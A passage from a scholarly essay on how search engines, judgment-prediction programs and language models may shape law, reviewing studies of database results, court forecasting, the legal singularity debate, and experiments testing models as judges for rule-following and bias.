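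Berring expected computers to break this cycle. By the 1990s a lawyer could search the full text of cases for any combination of words and so in effect create a new index for each question. Delgado and Stefancic replied in 2007 that electronic searching had many of the same limits. *Using Principles of Critical Information Theory to Teach Progressive Approaches* (Krishnaswami, 2021) quotes their view that a new theory depends on someone who "sees old material in a new light". A person has to have the idea before typing in the words. Librarians now call this line of work Critical Legal Research, a name that *Legal Research and Its Discontents* (Mignanelli, 2021) credits to Nicholas Stump.

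### The same search in six databases

Mart tested how much search results depend on the choice of database. In 2013 Mart searched four databases for "right to receive information", a concept from free speech law. Of the forty cases in the four top-ten lists, 28 appeared in only one list, and none appeared in all four. Mart repeated the search in 2016. Every Fastcase result was new, and so were seven of the ten from Lexis, although all seven were already in its database in 2013. The law on the subject had hardly changed, so most of the difference came from the ranking formulas.

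For the main study, research assistants ran fifty searches in each of six databases and read the first ten results each time, 3,000 in all. They limited each search to the published decisions of the same courts, so the pools of cases were nearly identical. On average, 40 per cent of the cases appeared in only one database and about 7 per cent appeared in all six. The assistants judged 67 per cent of Westlaw's results relevant, 57 per cent of Lexis's and 40 to 45 per cent of the others', though they agreed only moderately about what counted as relevant. Even Lexis and Westlaw, the two market leaders, shared only 28 per cent of their top ten cases, according to the ABA Journal.

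These results count against the idea that search tools impose a single view of the law, because the lists would then look much more alike. But many lawyers can afford only one or two databases, and the companies treat their formulas as trade secrets, so a lawyer can't tell what is missing from a list or why. Mart speculates that Westlaw and Lexis did better because their programs draw on older classification schemes. If so, the nineteenth-century categories still affect which cases lawyers see.

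Some ranking formulas also favour cases that are already prominent. Ravel ranked cases partly by how often later cases cited them, and researchers who studied Google Scholar concluded that it gave citation counts the most weight. Suppose two precedents are equally useful, but one has 40 citations and the other 30. The first appears higher in the results, so more lawyers read and cite it, and the gap grows even though nobody has compared the two on their merits.

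### How a program forecasts a judgment

Programs that forecast judgments learn from past cases labelled with their results. Researchers studied the US Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights most, and the accuracy figures for the two courts measured different things.

Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn compared a program's forecasts of Supreme Court decisions in the 2002 term with those of a panel of legal experts, all made before the Court decided the cases. The program used six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It had no information about precedents or legal arguments. It was right in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for the experts, although the experts did slightly better at forecasting the votes of individual justices.

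In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman extended this approach to almost two centuries of decisions. Using only information available before each ruling, their model predicted 70.2 per cent of outcomes correctly. The Court mostly takes cases to correct lower courts' decisions, and in recent decades it has reversed about two thirds of them, so always guessing "reverse" would also do fairly well. Over the last hundred years of the data, the model beat the best simple guessing rule by nearly five percentage points.

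In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and three colleagues reported that their program predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy. They used 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life. The court had found a violation in half of them, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The program counted words and short phrases in the text of each case, but the researchers did not have the parties' original papers, so they took the text from the published judgments. The judges had already chosen which facts to include, so the program was partly recognising a decision that had already been made.

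In 2020, Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling made the test harder by training models on the same court's earlier cases and testing them on later ones. Accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent. A model using only the judges' surnames was 65 per cent accurate. In 2023, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on judgment prediction and found that only about 7 per cent actually forecast decisions.

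By 2026, developers no longer had to pick six facts or count phrases, because a language model could process a whole case file. The early figures are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do, although a higher score still means only closer agreement with past courts.

### The case for a legal singularity

Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, law professors in Toronto, have proposed the most ambitious plan for such programs. *The Legal Singularity* (2023) describes a future legal order able to resolve "practically all types of legal uncertainty in real time and on demand". Alarie co-founded Blue J, which began by selling forecasts of tax disputes and now mainly sells a language model that answers tax questions. Mignanelli complains that the book discusses the financial interests of lawyers who might resist the singularity but not those of its promoters.

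Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, sets out Aidid and Alarie's case before attacking it. They treat uncertainty as a main source of injustice because it makes legal advice expensive, lets powerful people exploit unclear rules, and makes results depend on the parties' wealth. CLS writers made much the same complaint about open-ended doctrine.

Suppose a company treats a cleaner as self-employed and pays no overtime. Courts weigh several factors to decide whether the cleaner is an employee, such as who sets the hours and who supplies the equipment, and a lawyer's advice might cost more than the claim is worth. For a few dollars, a program trained on several hundred earlier rulings could estimate that courts would call the cleaner an employee in 85 per cent of such cases. The company's lawyers may already know this from experience, but now the cleaner knows it too and can bargain accordingly.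 Two cleaners with the same facts would also get the same estimate, which could reduce bias in how the law is applied.

As evidence that this is feasible, Aidid and Alarie offer their own models of the economic substance doctrine, under which American courts disregard transactions whose only real purpose is to cut a tax bill. The models are more than 90 per cent accurate, which shows that a doctrine written as a vague standard can produce regular results, as Yablon argued. But this is one doctrine in one field, and the accuracy figure means little unless we know how often the government wins these cases.

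Aidid and Alarie accuse their critics of elitism. They say that people who praise the richness of legal argument treat lawyers as heroes and everyone else as minor characters, and that a litigant with a home or livelihood at stake has not volunteered for an experiment. They also use critical theory to answer Robert Weber, who objected in 2020 that the legal singularity would undermine universal rules, which express the equality of citizens. They reply that critical scholars have long shown how "universal" rules overlook particular groups, so rules that adjust to the person might be fairer.

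Quick, cheap predictions are a serious reply to anyone who defends legal uncertainty for its own sake, because someone facing eviction gains little from knowing that the law is open to interpretation. But they do not answer the objection that past decisions may be unfair. If courts have usually ruled against people in a cleaner's position, the cleaner will learn this quickly and cheaply from a prediction program.

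### How a forecast can become the rule

Law professor Frank Pasquale argues that in computational law, "traces of the legal process" are mistaken for the process itself. He also worries that people will learn to describe their problems in whatever form a program accepts, and that claims that don't fit will fail before anyone considers them.

In 2020, Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou compared the way law develops with the way neural networks learn. The networks use backpropagation, which traces each error back through the model and adjusts the weights that caused it. Deakin and Markou think appeals do something similar when higher courts correct lower ones, so a program can plausibly imitate that part of the law. But judges also stretch old concepts to cover new facts, and change the concepts as they do so. Deakin and Markou call this forward-propagation. Traynor did it in *Drennan* when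 he applied the implied promise from cases about rewards to a paving bid. They doubt that a program trained on past outcomes can do the same.

The computer scientist Reuben Binns pointed out that a new precedent can overrule all the old ones, whereas a new example in training data is only one more example. Suppose courts have applied a rule in 500 cases and the highest court then abolishes it. If a model is trained on all 501 decisions, the one that abolished the rule makes up only 0.2 per cent of its training data. This objection has weakened since developers began to build systems that look up current law and read it before answering, because these can apply a new ruling the day after it appears. The objection still applies to a program that has only a table of past results.

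Mignanelli goes further than these critics, arguing that if law is indeterminate "to any extent", computational law "reifies" it rather than predicting what it is. Where the law leaves two results open, a program has no single answer to find. It reports the more common result, lawyers and judges treat that report as the law, and the other result disappears. Mignanelli calls this danger "stare decisis on steroids" (stare decisis is the practice of following precedent).

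This claim is too strong as stated. The law is open in some cases but settled in many others, and a correct forecast in a settled case only matches the existing rule. Even in an open case, a forecast of 70 per cent shows the user that the law could go either way. A forecast holds the law in place only if people act differently because of it.

Prediction tools could hold the law in place by leading more people to settle. Under the settlement formula set out earlier, two sides go to court only when they disagree enough about the claimant's chance of winning to outweigh their costs. If both trust the same program's forecast, they no longer disagree, so they will settle however much the claim is worth, as long as going to court costs anything. This would save both sides money, but it would also remove a case in which a court might have changed the rule, and the next year's forecast would be based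 on the same old decisions.

American tenants' law shows how prediction tools could impede legal change. In 1966, tenants at Clifton Terrace, an apartment complex in Washington, D.C., stopped paying rent and offered to prove about 1,500 housing code violations. Under the traditional rule, tenants owed rent regardless of the building's condition, and two courts ruled for the landlord. In *Javins v. First National Realty* (1970), a federal appeals court held that a lease includes a promise to keep the home habitable, and courts in most other states later adopted similar rules. A program trained on decisions from before 1966 would have predicted that the tenants had almost no chance of winning. If they had settled based on that prediction, they would have paid nearly all the rent.

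But the tenants' lawyers knew the old rule and fought on anyway. So did the lawyers who attacked school segregation, and Pauli Murray, who argued in a 1944 law school paper that the Supreme Court should overrule the decision that allowed it. People who want to change a rule value the precedent as well as the money, which the formula does not take into account. The danger is greatest for claimants with no organisation behind them, and for law offices that use forecasts to decide which clients to accept.

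### Two refinements from 2026

Markou has since developed the criticism with ideas from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann described law as autopoietic, or self-producing, because each legal decision builds on earlier legal decisions. He also distinguished expectations that people revise when events contradict them, such as a weather forecast, from those they keep, such as the rule against theft. People treat a theft as a breach of the rule, not a reason to revise it.

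Even an accurate prediction tool could turn bias in how a law is applied into something that works like bias in the law itself. Suppose a law requires landlords to make repairs, but judges in one city seldom enforce it. Tenants can still point to the law and say that the judges are wrong. A program trained on those judges' decisions will forecast that tenants usually lose. If people begin to treat that forecast as the law, landlords in the city will in effect no longer be required to make repairs.

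Markou adds that under a legal singularity, discretion would move to the people who choose the training cases, features and cut-offs, and to the officials who buy the system. He thinks these choices are even less open to the public than litigation is, and that slow courts are useful because they give people time to object. This point about who makes the choices is strong on its own, but his conclusion that the result would no longer be law depends on accepting Luhmann's definition of law. People who could finally afford a legal answer might not care whether it counts as law.

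In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) proposes using AI models to restrain judges rather than replace them. The essay is mainly about the similarities between judging and training AI systems to follow human values. One proposal is to train a model on the precedents a judge relied on, related areas of law, and principles the public has agreed on in advance. The model would then assess whether the ruling plausibly extends those precedents. In another version, a language model would convert past cases into lists of numbers, and a second program would learn which lists go with a finding of liability. The second program would then flag any judge's decision that did not fit the pattern.

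The proposed check has clear advantages over a forecast. It comes after the judge has decided, so the case still goes to court. It could also expose bias in how a judge applies the law, such as accepting an excuse from one kind of defendant and rejecting it from another.

*Drennan* is a good test of the idea. A program trained in 1957 on disputes over mistaken bids would have learned from *Baird*, and it might well have flagged Traynor's decision the next year as a departure. Yet Traynor's answer became the usual rule. Caputo notes that such a model would have to allow for legal change, and gives the example of free speech law, where American courts once let the government punish speech that created a "clear and present danger" but later required "imminent lawless action".

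It is harder to decide which departures the model should allow. Caputo accepts Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and unlike in endless ways, so someone has to decide which likenesses count. Felix Cohen made the same argument about precedent in 1931. Caputo would let the public settle the principles before anyone knows which cases they will affect. People may find that easier than agreeing on a particular lawsuit, but they would still have to choose between self-reliance and mutual obligation, as Hand and Traynor did. A flag could still be useful if the judge only had to explain the departure. It would do more harm if judges avoided being flagged to protect their careers, which is also the risk with the Chinese systems that warn of unusual sentences.

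### Whether the tools narrow the law in practice

The best evidence that search affects judges comes from an experiment with Wikipedia. Neil Thompson, Brian Flanagan and three colleagues had law students write more than 150 new articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions. They put a randomly chosen half online and held back the rest. In a study released in 2022, they reported that a Wikipedia article raised a decision's citations by more than 20 per cent. The increase came mainly from the High Court, where judges have heavier workloads. The wording of judgments also moved closer to the wording of the articles.

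Because the decisions given Wikipedia articles were chosen at random, they were no better on average than the others. The experiment therefore shows that judges cite what is easy to find, but not that they cite a narrower range of cases. The articles drew attention to decisions that had lacked one, and a tool that did the same for neglected precedents could widen the range that judges cite.

Research on other fields gives conflicting answers about whether citations are becoming more concentrated. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans studied 34 million scientific articles and found that, as journals went online, authors cited newer work and concentrated on fewer articles. A year later Vincent Larivière and two colleagues reported that citations had become less concentrated over the twentieth century. Lawyers also have a reason to look beyond the most popular sources, because the other side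 may find what they missed.

Tools that write an answer may do more to hold the law in place than tools that return a list. *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (LawNext, 2025) describes a test in which the AI tools from Lexis and Westlaw answered one question correctly, in much the same form and with largely the same authorities. A third tool, Vincent AI, also gave the right answer but cited different cases. One question is weak evidence, and good tools should cite the same statute when a single statute governs. But a lawyer who once skimmed ten cases may now read one paragraph that mentions three. To test whether this narrows legal argument, researchers would have to compare briefs by similar lawyers with and without the tools, counting the arguments as well as the citations.

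### What software adds to precedent

Precedent is meant to hold the law in place, which lets people plan and stops judges from treating similar litigants differently. To object to software for favouring past decisions, a critic therefore has to show that it does so in a way that is harder to challenge than precedent.

A court following precedent gives weight to reasoned decisions, and more weight to those of higher courts. A program trained on outcomes, by contrast, may give a default judgment against a tenant who never appeared the same weight as a ruling after a full trial. Routine results that no judge gave reasons for can then influence later tenants' cases.

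Forecasts are also harder to challenge than rulings. A judge who follows an old case has to explain why the new one is similar, and the losing side can attack that explanation on appeal. If a lawyer turns a tenant away because a program gives the claim a 12 per cent chance of success, there is no ruling to criticise or appeal. The tenant may never learn that the forecast was based on cases involving a different kind of landlord.

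Forecasts can also help people who want to change the law. A tenants' organisation could compare predictions for the same claim before different judges and bring its test case where a new argument had the best chance. Insurers and large landlords could do the same, and they have many more cases to choose from.

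## What happens when language models answer legal questions or decide cases

A forecasting program estimates what a court will do, but a language model can also write a decision and give reasons for it. Researchers can therefore give a model the same case file that human judges used and compare the results. The newest models they have tested follow clear legal rules more reliably than judges do. Where the law leaves a choice, a model's answer can depend on which company built it, and sometimes on whether a parent in the case is the mother or the father.

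### One war crimes appeal, decided a hundred times

Posner and Saran reused the war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. They told GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to act as an appeals judge. As before, the precedent either supported the conviction or pointed to reversal, and the defendant was either the remorseful Horvat or the defiant Vuković. They ran each of the four combinations 25 times, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, set high enough for the answers to vary. The trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent.

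The defendant's character made no measurable difference to GPT-4o's decisions, but the precedent did. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, and in about 38 of 50 when the precedent pointed to reversal. It differed most from the judges in Horvat's case when the precedent supported convicting him. Most judges reversed, while GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times. Its explanations cited precedent in 99 of the 100 runs and never mentioned policy.

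GPT-4o was still an imperfect formalist, since it upheld the conviction about three times in four even when the precedent favored the defendant. These decisions were not legal errors, because the precedent was not binding. Posner and Saran suspect that the model learned a tendency to uphold decisions from real appeals, most of which fail. If so, it was treating the lower court's decision as a baseline, which helps whoever won there (the prosecution, when a defendant appeals a conviction).

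The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed that work as irrelevant to guilt. They also gave it "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers" (1949), in which Lon Fuller imagined five judges disagreeing about trapped cavers who had killed and eaten a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction. But when told to adopt each judge's philosophy in turn, including legal realism, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it gave policy reasons for the rule in the precedent.

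Posner and Saran reported "no success" with such prompts in the abstract of their first version, from January 2025. The published article includes one exception. When they asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had been right, the defendant's character did affect its answers. Telling a model to be a judge may make it imitate the way judges describe their own work.

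Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six newer models, and all but GPT-4.1 decided more like law students than like judges. In eight of these tests, the model could read every document in full. The defendant's character made a difference in four of the eight, though in one of those the effect ran opposite to the judges' sympathy. It made no difference for Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent model. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had removed the subtle cues about character. This seems unlikely, because by their own account those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full.

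Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because otherwise law students would be better judges than them too. This argument is weak because students may well be better than judges at applying one precedent to agreed facts, which is close to what law school exams test, and worse at the rest of a judge's job.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

In the second experiment, Posner and Saran (2026, *Silicon Formalism*) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute, the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker was badly injured while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap.

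Some versions of the case took place in a Wyoming court, where the rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others took place in South Dakota, where a looser standard tells judges to look for whichever state has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute and use its law. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They always put the accident in one state and both homes in the other, so the Wyoming rule and the South Dakota standard gave opposite answers.

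By this measure, the judges followed the law 52 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs. GPT-5's result did not change when the researchers told it that it was in an experiment and should consider sympathy. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 per cent and GPT-4o 90 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it applied the law of the shared home state every time, which was wrong in every Wyoming case.

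The judges applied the Kansas cap less often than the law required. Only 31 per cent applied it, when 46 per cent would have if they had followed the law exactly. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the Wyoming rule and 17 under the looser South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran think many judges found it unjust to deny a badly hurt woman full compensation, and that the standard gave them "cover" to avoid doing so. Most of the written explanations, by judges and by GPT-5, did not mention what the cap would cost her. With only about eight judges for each version of the case, the numbers are rough, but they fit Kennedy's picture of a judge who looks for a legal way to reach the result that seems fair.

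Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has a single right answer. The text that South Dakota follows lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and says only that the shared home state is "likely" to matter most. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place in Kansas. If that was a permissible reading, the judge made no error, and the gap between judges and GPT-5 is smaller than reported. GPT-5 chose the same permissible reading in all 100 South Dakota runs, so it applied the standard as if it were a rule.

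### Mothers, fathers and defendants

Custody law leaves much more room for choice. Czech judges must decide by the child's best interest, and the law does not distinguish between mothers and fathers. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) cite Unger for the view that law is not neutral and test whether language models are neutral. They were concerned about people who cannot afford a lawyer and ask a chatbot what to expect.

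The researchers described a divorcing couple, Adam and Eve, and asked four models how a Czech court should divide the children's time. Each prompt added one of nine facts that might count against a parent, such as depression, heavy drinking, violence, or moving the children three hours away without the other parent's consent. The fact applied to Adam in some prompts and to Eve in others. A second set of prompts called the couple "Parent1" and "Parent2". They ran each prompt 20 times per model and got 2,494 usable answers from 2,880 attempts. The largest differences came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic. The table gives the average share of the children's time that it awarded to the parent with the damaging fact.

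| Fact about the parent | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the children away | 29% | 70% | 34% | 65% |
| Was violent towards the other parent | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Repeatedly hurt the children | 8% | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| Regularly injected drugs | 19% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The names explain only a small part of the gap in the first row, since Parent2 still received nearly twice as much time as Parent1. Like Eve, Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less. A court might properly give weight to who had looked after the children, but the model may also have taken the parental leave as a sign that Parent2 was the mother. In the next two rows, the model treated the unnamed parents almost identically, so the gaps between the named parents seem to come from the names.

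The third row is hard to believe because a mother who hurts her children gets two thirds of the time. The model's answers to that prompt also varied enormously. One possible explanation is that the model sometimes listed the parents' shares in a different order from the one the researchers' program expected, so the program recorded Adam's share as Eve's. Readers can't check this because the researchers generally kept only the extracted numbers, not the models' full answers. The same mistake could have affected other rows.

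The other models treated mothers and fathers more alike. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave a mother who moved the children away 54 per cent of the children's time and a father who did so 50 per cent, while GPT-5 nano slightly favoured the father. Averaged over all nine facts, every model gave Eve more time than Adam, by 3 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and nearly 18 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers call their results preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance. They always introduced Adam first and mostly used small, cheap models. A preference for mothers would match Czech practice, since courts there gave mothers sole custody in 64.5 per cent of cases in 2024, but the study does not show that the models learned it from Czech judgments.

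*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, of sentencing by 16 models. It took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or the judge's age, to produce 177,100 versions of the facts. Even at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness, altering a detail changed the sentence in more than 15 per cent of cases on average.

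Such changes could be random, so the researchers also checked whether a detail consistently made sentences longer or shorter. They made 96 comparisons for each model and counted a difference as a bias if chance would produce it less than 10 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce about ten apparent biases per model. Fourteen of the fifteen models they tested at zero temperature had significantly more than that. Where sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences than men, and where household registration mattered, rural people received longer ones than city people. Earlier studies had found the same patterns in real courts. Some models also treated people differently because of their sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments seldom record, so that bias probably came from other training text.

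Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased. This matches the invented court described earlier, where the most biased model had the lowest error. But none of the models predicted sentences well, and on average they missed by more than five years. Most were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, though a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was not clearly fairer. Neither this study nor the Czech one tested a model as strong as GPT-5. Their results could therefore differ from GPT-5's perfect score because the models were weaker or because the questions were different, since choosing between two states' laws allows less discretion than choosing a number of years.

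### Why a wavering model does not prove that the law is open

If a model gives different answers to the same legal question, the law might seem to leave that question open. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They had a model reduce each case to its facts and the best argument for each side, and change the names. They then asked three leading models 20 times each about each case, at a temperature of zero, which side should win. Claude 3.5 gave both answers on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis.

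The models' wavering answers are poor evidence about the law, even though they seem to demonstrate the indeterminacy thesis. Judges had disagreed about all 500 cases, so all were open in the ordinary sense, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on nearly nine in ten. A model can therefore answer consistently even where the law is unsettled.

If open law caused the wavering, the three models should mostly have wavered on the same questions. All three wavered on 24 of the 500, compared with about 12 expected by chance if the models wavered independently. The overlap was real but small, so most of the wavering came from the individual models. Rounding may cause some of it. Computers round decimals as they add long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two possible next words are almost tied, that difference can change which one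 the model picks, and this may change the rest of the answer.

A program's inconsistent answers don't prove that the law is unsettled, since a faulty program could waver over whether a 25-year-old can be US president, which the Constitution clearly forbids. The expert's reading is better evidence, because the expert found competent arguments on both sides. But the researchers deliberately picked cases that had divided judges, so their sample cannot show how common such cases are.

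The models' answers also matched one another on 70 to 79 per cent of questions but matched the courts' decisions on only 46 to 54 per cent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side in some questions, or that the models may share tendencies from similar training.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, examine the narrower practice of asking a chatbot what a word in a contract or statute means. An American appeals judge had tried this with "landscaping" in an insurance policy, and two law professors had recommended the method for contracts. Grimmelmann and his co-authors worked through the proponents' own examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question could change the answer, often in ways that would have changed who won.

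A language model's answer about what a word means can change when the question is reworded. Even a reliable answer may measure the wrong thing, because a model's prediction of the next word may not match what people mean by a term like "landscaping". Newer models have made more progress on reliability than on matching what people mean. According to *Prompting from the bench* (2025), rewording a question has relatively little effect on GPT-5 when it reasons before answering, but its answers are still a poor match for people's judgments about meaning.

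A well-written opinion used to suggest that someone had worked through the law, and Grimmelmann and colleagues warn more broadly that fluent text from a machine doesn't give that assurance. CLS writers would have asked whether a well-written opinion ever did, since the judges in the war crimes experiment also wrote sound legal explanations that left out what had influenced them.

### Models that consistently disagree

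Some models consistently disagree with one another, though each gives consistent advice. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, by Rizner, reports an experiment in which two researchers at Filevine, a legal software company, collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models. In the scenario, a person who has made a contract receives a better offer and could break the contract, pay the other side's full loss and still come out ahead. All the models correctly calculated that breaking the contract would be profitable once the new offer passed about $2,001. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent.

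GPT-5's position matches Holmes's view in "The Path of the Law" that a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it. Other lawyers think that a promise should be kept even when breaking it would be profitable. These views are close to Kennedy's individualism and altruism, and the choice between them could not be settled by calculation, since the models agreed on the arithmetic. The researchers think that the companies' different guardrails may explain the gap between the models. Telling the models to act as the client's lawyer did not bring their advice closer together. It raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of advising a breach by 24 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.

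The models were advising on what to do within the law, not ruling on what it required. American courts generally let people break a contract if they pay for the loss, so neither model made a legal error. But the study shows that strong models can differ widely when the law leaves a choice, and that users may unknowingly make that choice when they pick a supplier.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, sees an advantage in how much language models have absorbed from ordinary people. Judges often have to ask what a reasonable person would think, as in the well-known case about whether a Pepsi advertisement was a real offer of a fighter jet, and they usually have only their own intuition to go on. Arbel used language models to repeat three published studies of public opinion, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced several patterns that differ from legal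 textbooks. For example, like the people in the original study, they judged hidden fees more enforceable than fair.

With such a tool, a judge who departs from the popular view would have to admit it and explain why. Arbel accepts that the models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at measuring how much. A CLS writer would object instead that people may think hidden fees are binding because courts have long enforced fine print. A judge who enforces a fee because the public expects it would then be relying on an expectation that earlier judges created. The finding also fits poorly with the CLS account of legitimation, since the people in the study still saw that the fees were unfair.

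### Whether perfect rule-following answers the critics

If models keep improving and apply every clear rule correctly, this would remove one of the critics' main complaints, that judges present their own preferences as legal necessity. In one Wyoming version of the car accident case, only a third of the judges applied the rule, while GPT-5 always did. The rule was clear, so the judges' disagreement did not show that the law left the answer open. If judges in a city seldom enforce landlords' duty to make repairs, a model that applied the statute would give tenants what the legislature had promised them. Using such a model would also make bias in the law itself easier to see, because nobody could blame the results on harsh or careless judges.

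But that bias would remain in the Kansas damages cap, for example, even though GPT-5 would apply the cap without error. Suppose two people suffer the same injury and a court values the pain of each at $750,000. One is a surgeon who also loses $1 million in earnings, and the other is a parent at home who loses $50,000. Under the cap, the surgeon receives $1.25 million of a $1.75 million loss, or 71 per cent, and the parent receives $300,000 of an $800,000 loss, or 37.5 per cent. The law professor Lucinda Finley found in 2004 that such caps reduce women's awards more than men's, because compensation for pain and similar losses makes up a larger share of what juries give women.

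Some of the worst results in American legal history came from judges who followed the law. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, disapproved of slavery, but in 1851 he refused to free Thomas Sims, who had escaped from slavery in Georgia, because he considered the Fugitive Slave Act constitutional. Federal officers sent Sims back. Posner and Saran make a milder version of this point, arguing that judges' freedom to depart from rules can prevent absurd or unpopular results. If a model never departs from a rule, the people the rule treats badly lose the chance of an exception.

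But departures don't reliably protect weaker parties. The judges who avoided the cap helped an injured woman, while the Georgia prosecutors and jurors in the Baldus study used their discretion in ways that gave Black victims' lives less weight. Nobody has measured whether judges' departures help weaker parties more often than they hurt them, and the answer probably differs between courts. Quietly avoiding a rule also leaves it in place for the next person. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for everyone because it violated the constitutional right to a jury trial.

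The Kansas decision also shows that the outcome of a case can depend on what counts as following the rules. The same court had upheld the cap in 2012, and an appeals court, bound by that ruling, had applied it. A model that followed precedent would have done the same, as would most conscientious human judges. But the highest court may overrule its own decisions, and the law doesn't specify when it should. Even a model that followed every rule would therefore need some view of which precedents to keep, and the contract experiment suggests that different companies' models might disagree about this too.

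Perfect rule-following is therefore a good answer to the complaint about hidden preferences in clear cases. It does not answer the complaint about the rules themselves, and open cases have no single rule to follow. If a hundred judges split 60 to 40 over an open question, people on the less popular side sometimes win, and their wins can become precedents. If every court used the same model, one side could win every time, even though the law would be no more settled.

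Posner and Saran suggest limiting AI judges to disputes governed by rules that apply mechanically and that people broadly accept, with human judges able to review the results. They imagine starting with low-stakes cases. Many of these would be small debt claims, and a sum that is trivial to a court may be a month's rent to the defendant. Defendants in such cases often never respond to the claim, so few would ask a human judge to review the result.

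## Whether automated output makes contested choices look objective

Few courts let software decide a case on its own. Usually a program produces a score, a list or a draft, and a judge decides. CLS writers argued that law makes unequal arrangements look fair by presenting choices as the neutral application of rules. Software could add to that effect if people treat a number or a polished draft as more objective than a judge's opinion. It could also make those choices easier to see, because the designer of a formula has to write down what a judge can leave unstated.

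### What the software does and what people still decide

Brazil's courts had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and Ferrari and colleagues report that each judge issues about 8.6 final rulings per working day. Several courts have built their own language models to help with the caseload. National rules issued in March 2025 let judges use these models for summaries and drafts, but a person must review the text, and judges may not ask a model what the result should be. That ban is hard to enforce because a draft judgment has to include a result.

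In 2024, China's Supreme People's Court introduced FaXin, a national legal model that alerts a supervisor whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. The record counts towards the judge's performance review. Litigants see the judgment but not the data or the program behind it. In Hangzhou, the Xiao Zhi system helped resolve one case from start to finish in under thirty minutes.

American courts are more cautious, apart from their use of risk scores. More than fifty are testing AI for tasks such as research and document review. New York's 2025 policy forbids judges from handing AI the decisions they are ethically obliged to make themselves. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way. In October 2025 it emerged that two federal trial judges had issued AI-drafted orders containing factual errors.

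Private arbitration may go further than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to submit on documents alone.

| Tool | What the software produces | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| ASSIS, Rio de Janeiro state court | Summaries and draft decisions | The result and the final text |
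| Xiao Zhi, Hangzhou | Summaries, draft judgments and, in some online disputes, the decision | Most results, though in some settings a judge who disagrees must explain why in writing |
| FaXin, China | A recommended result | The judgment, with an alert to a supervisor if it differs |
| Risk scores, United States | A risk level, often with a recommendation | Bail or the sentence |
| American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | A draft award | Whether to approve or change the award |

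Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has been unusually open about consulting language models. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) raised the question of whether Snell, who had installed an in-ground trampoline, was doing "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and asked ChatGPT and other models, whose answers supported calling the work landscaping. They did not affect the result because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

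In *United States v. Deleon*, later that year, the court had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him without touching him. Newsom put the question to three models ten times each and looked for a "common core" in the answers. Precedent already required the court to say yes, so the models' answers again did not affect the outcome.

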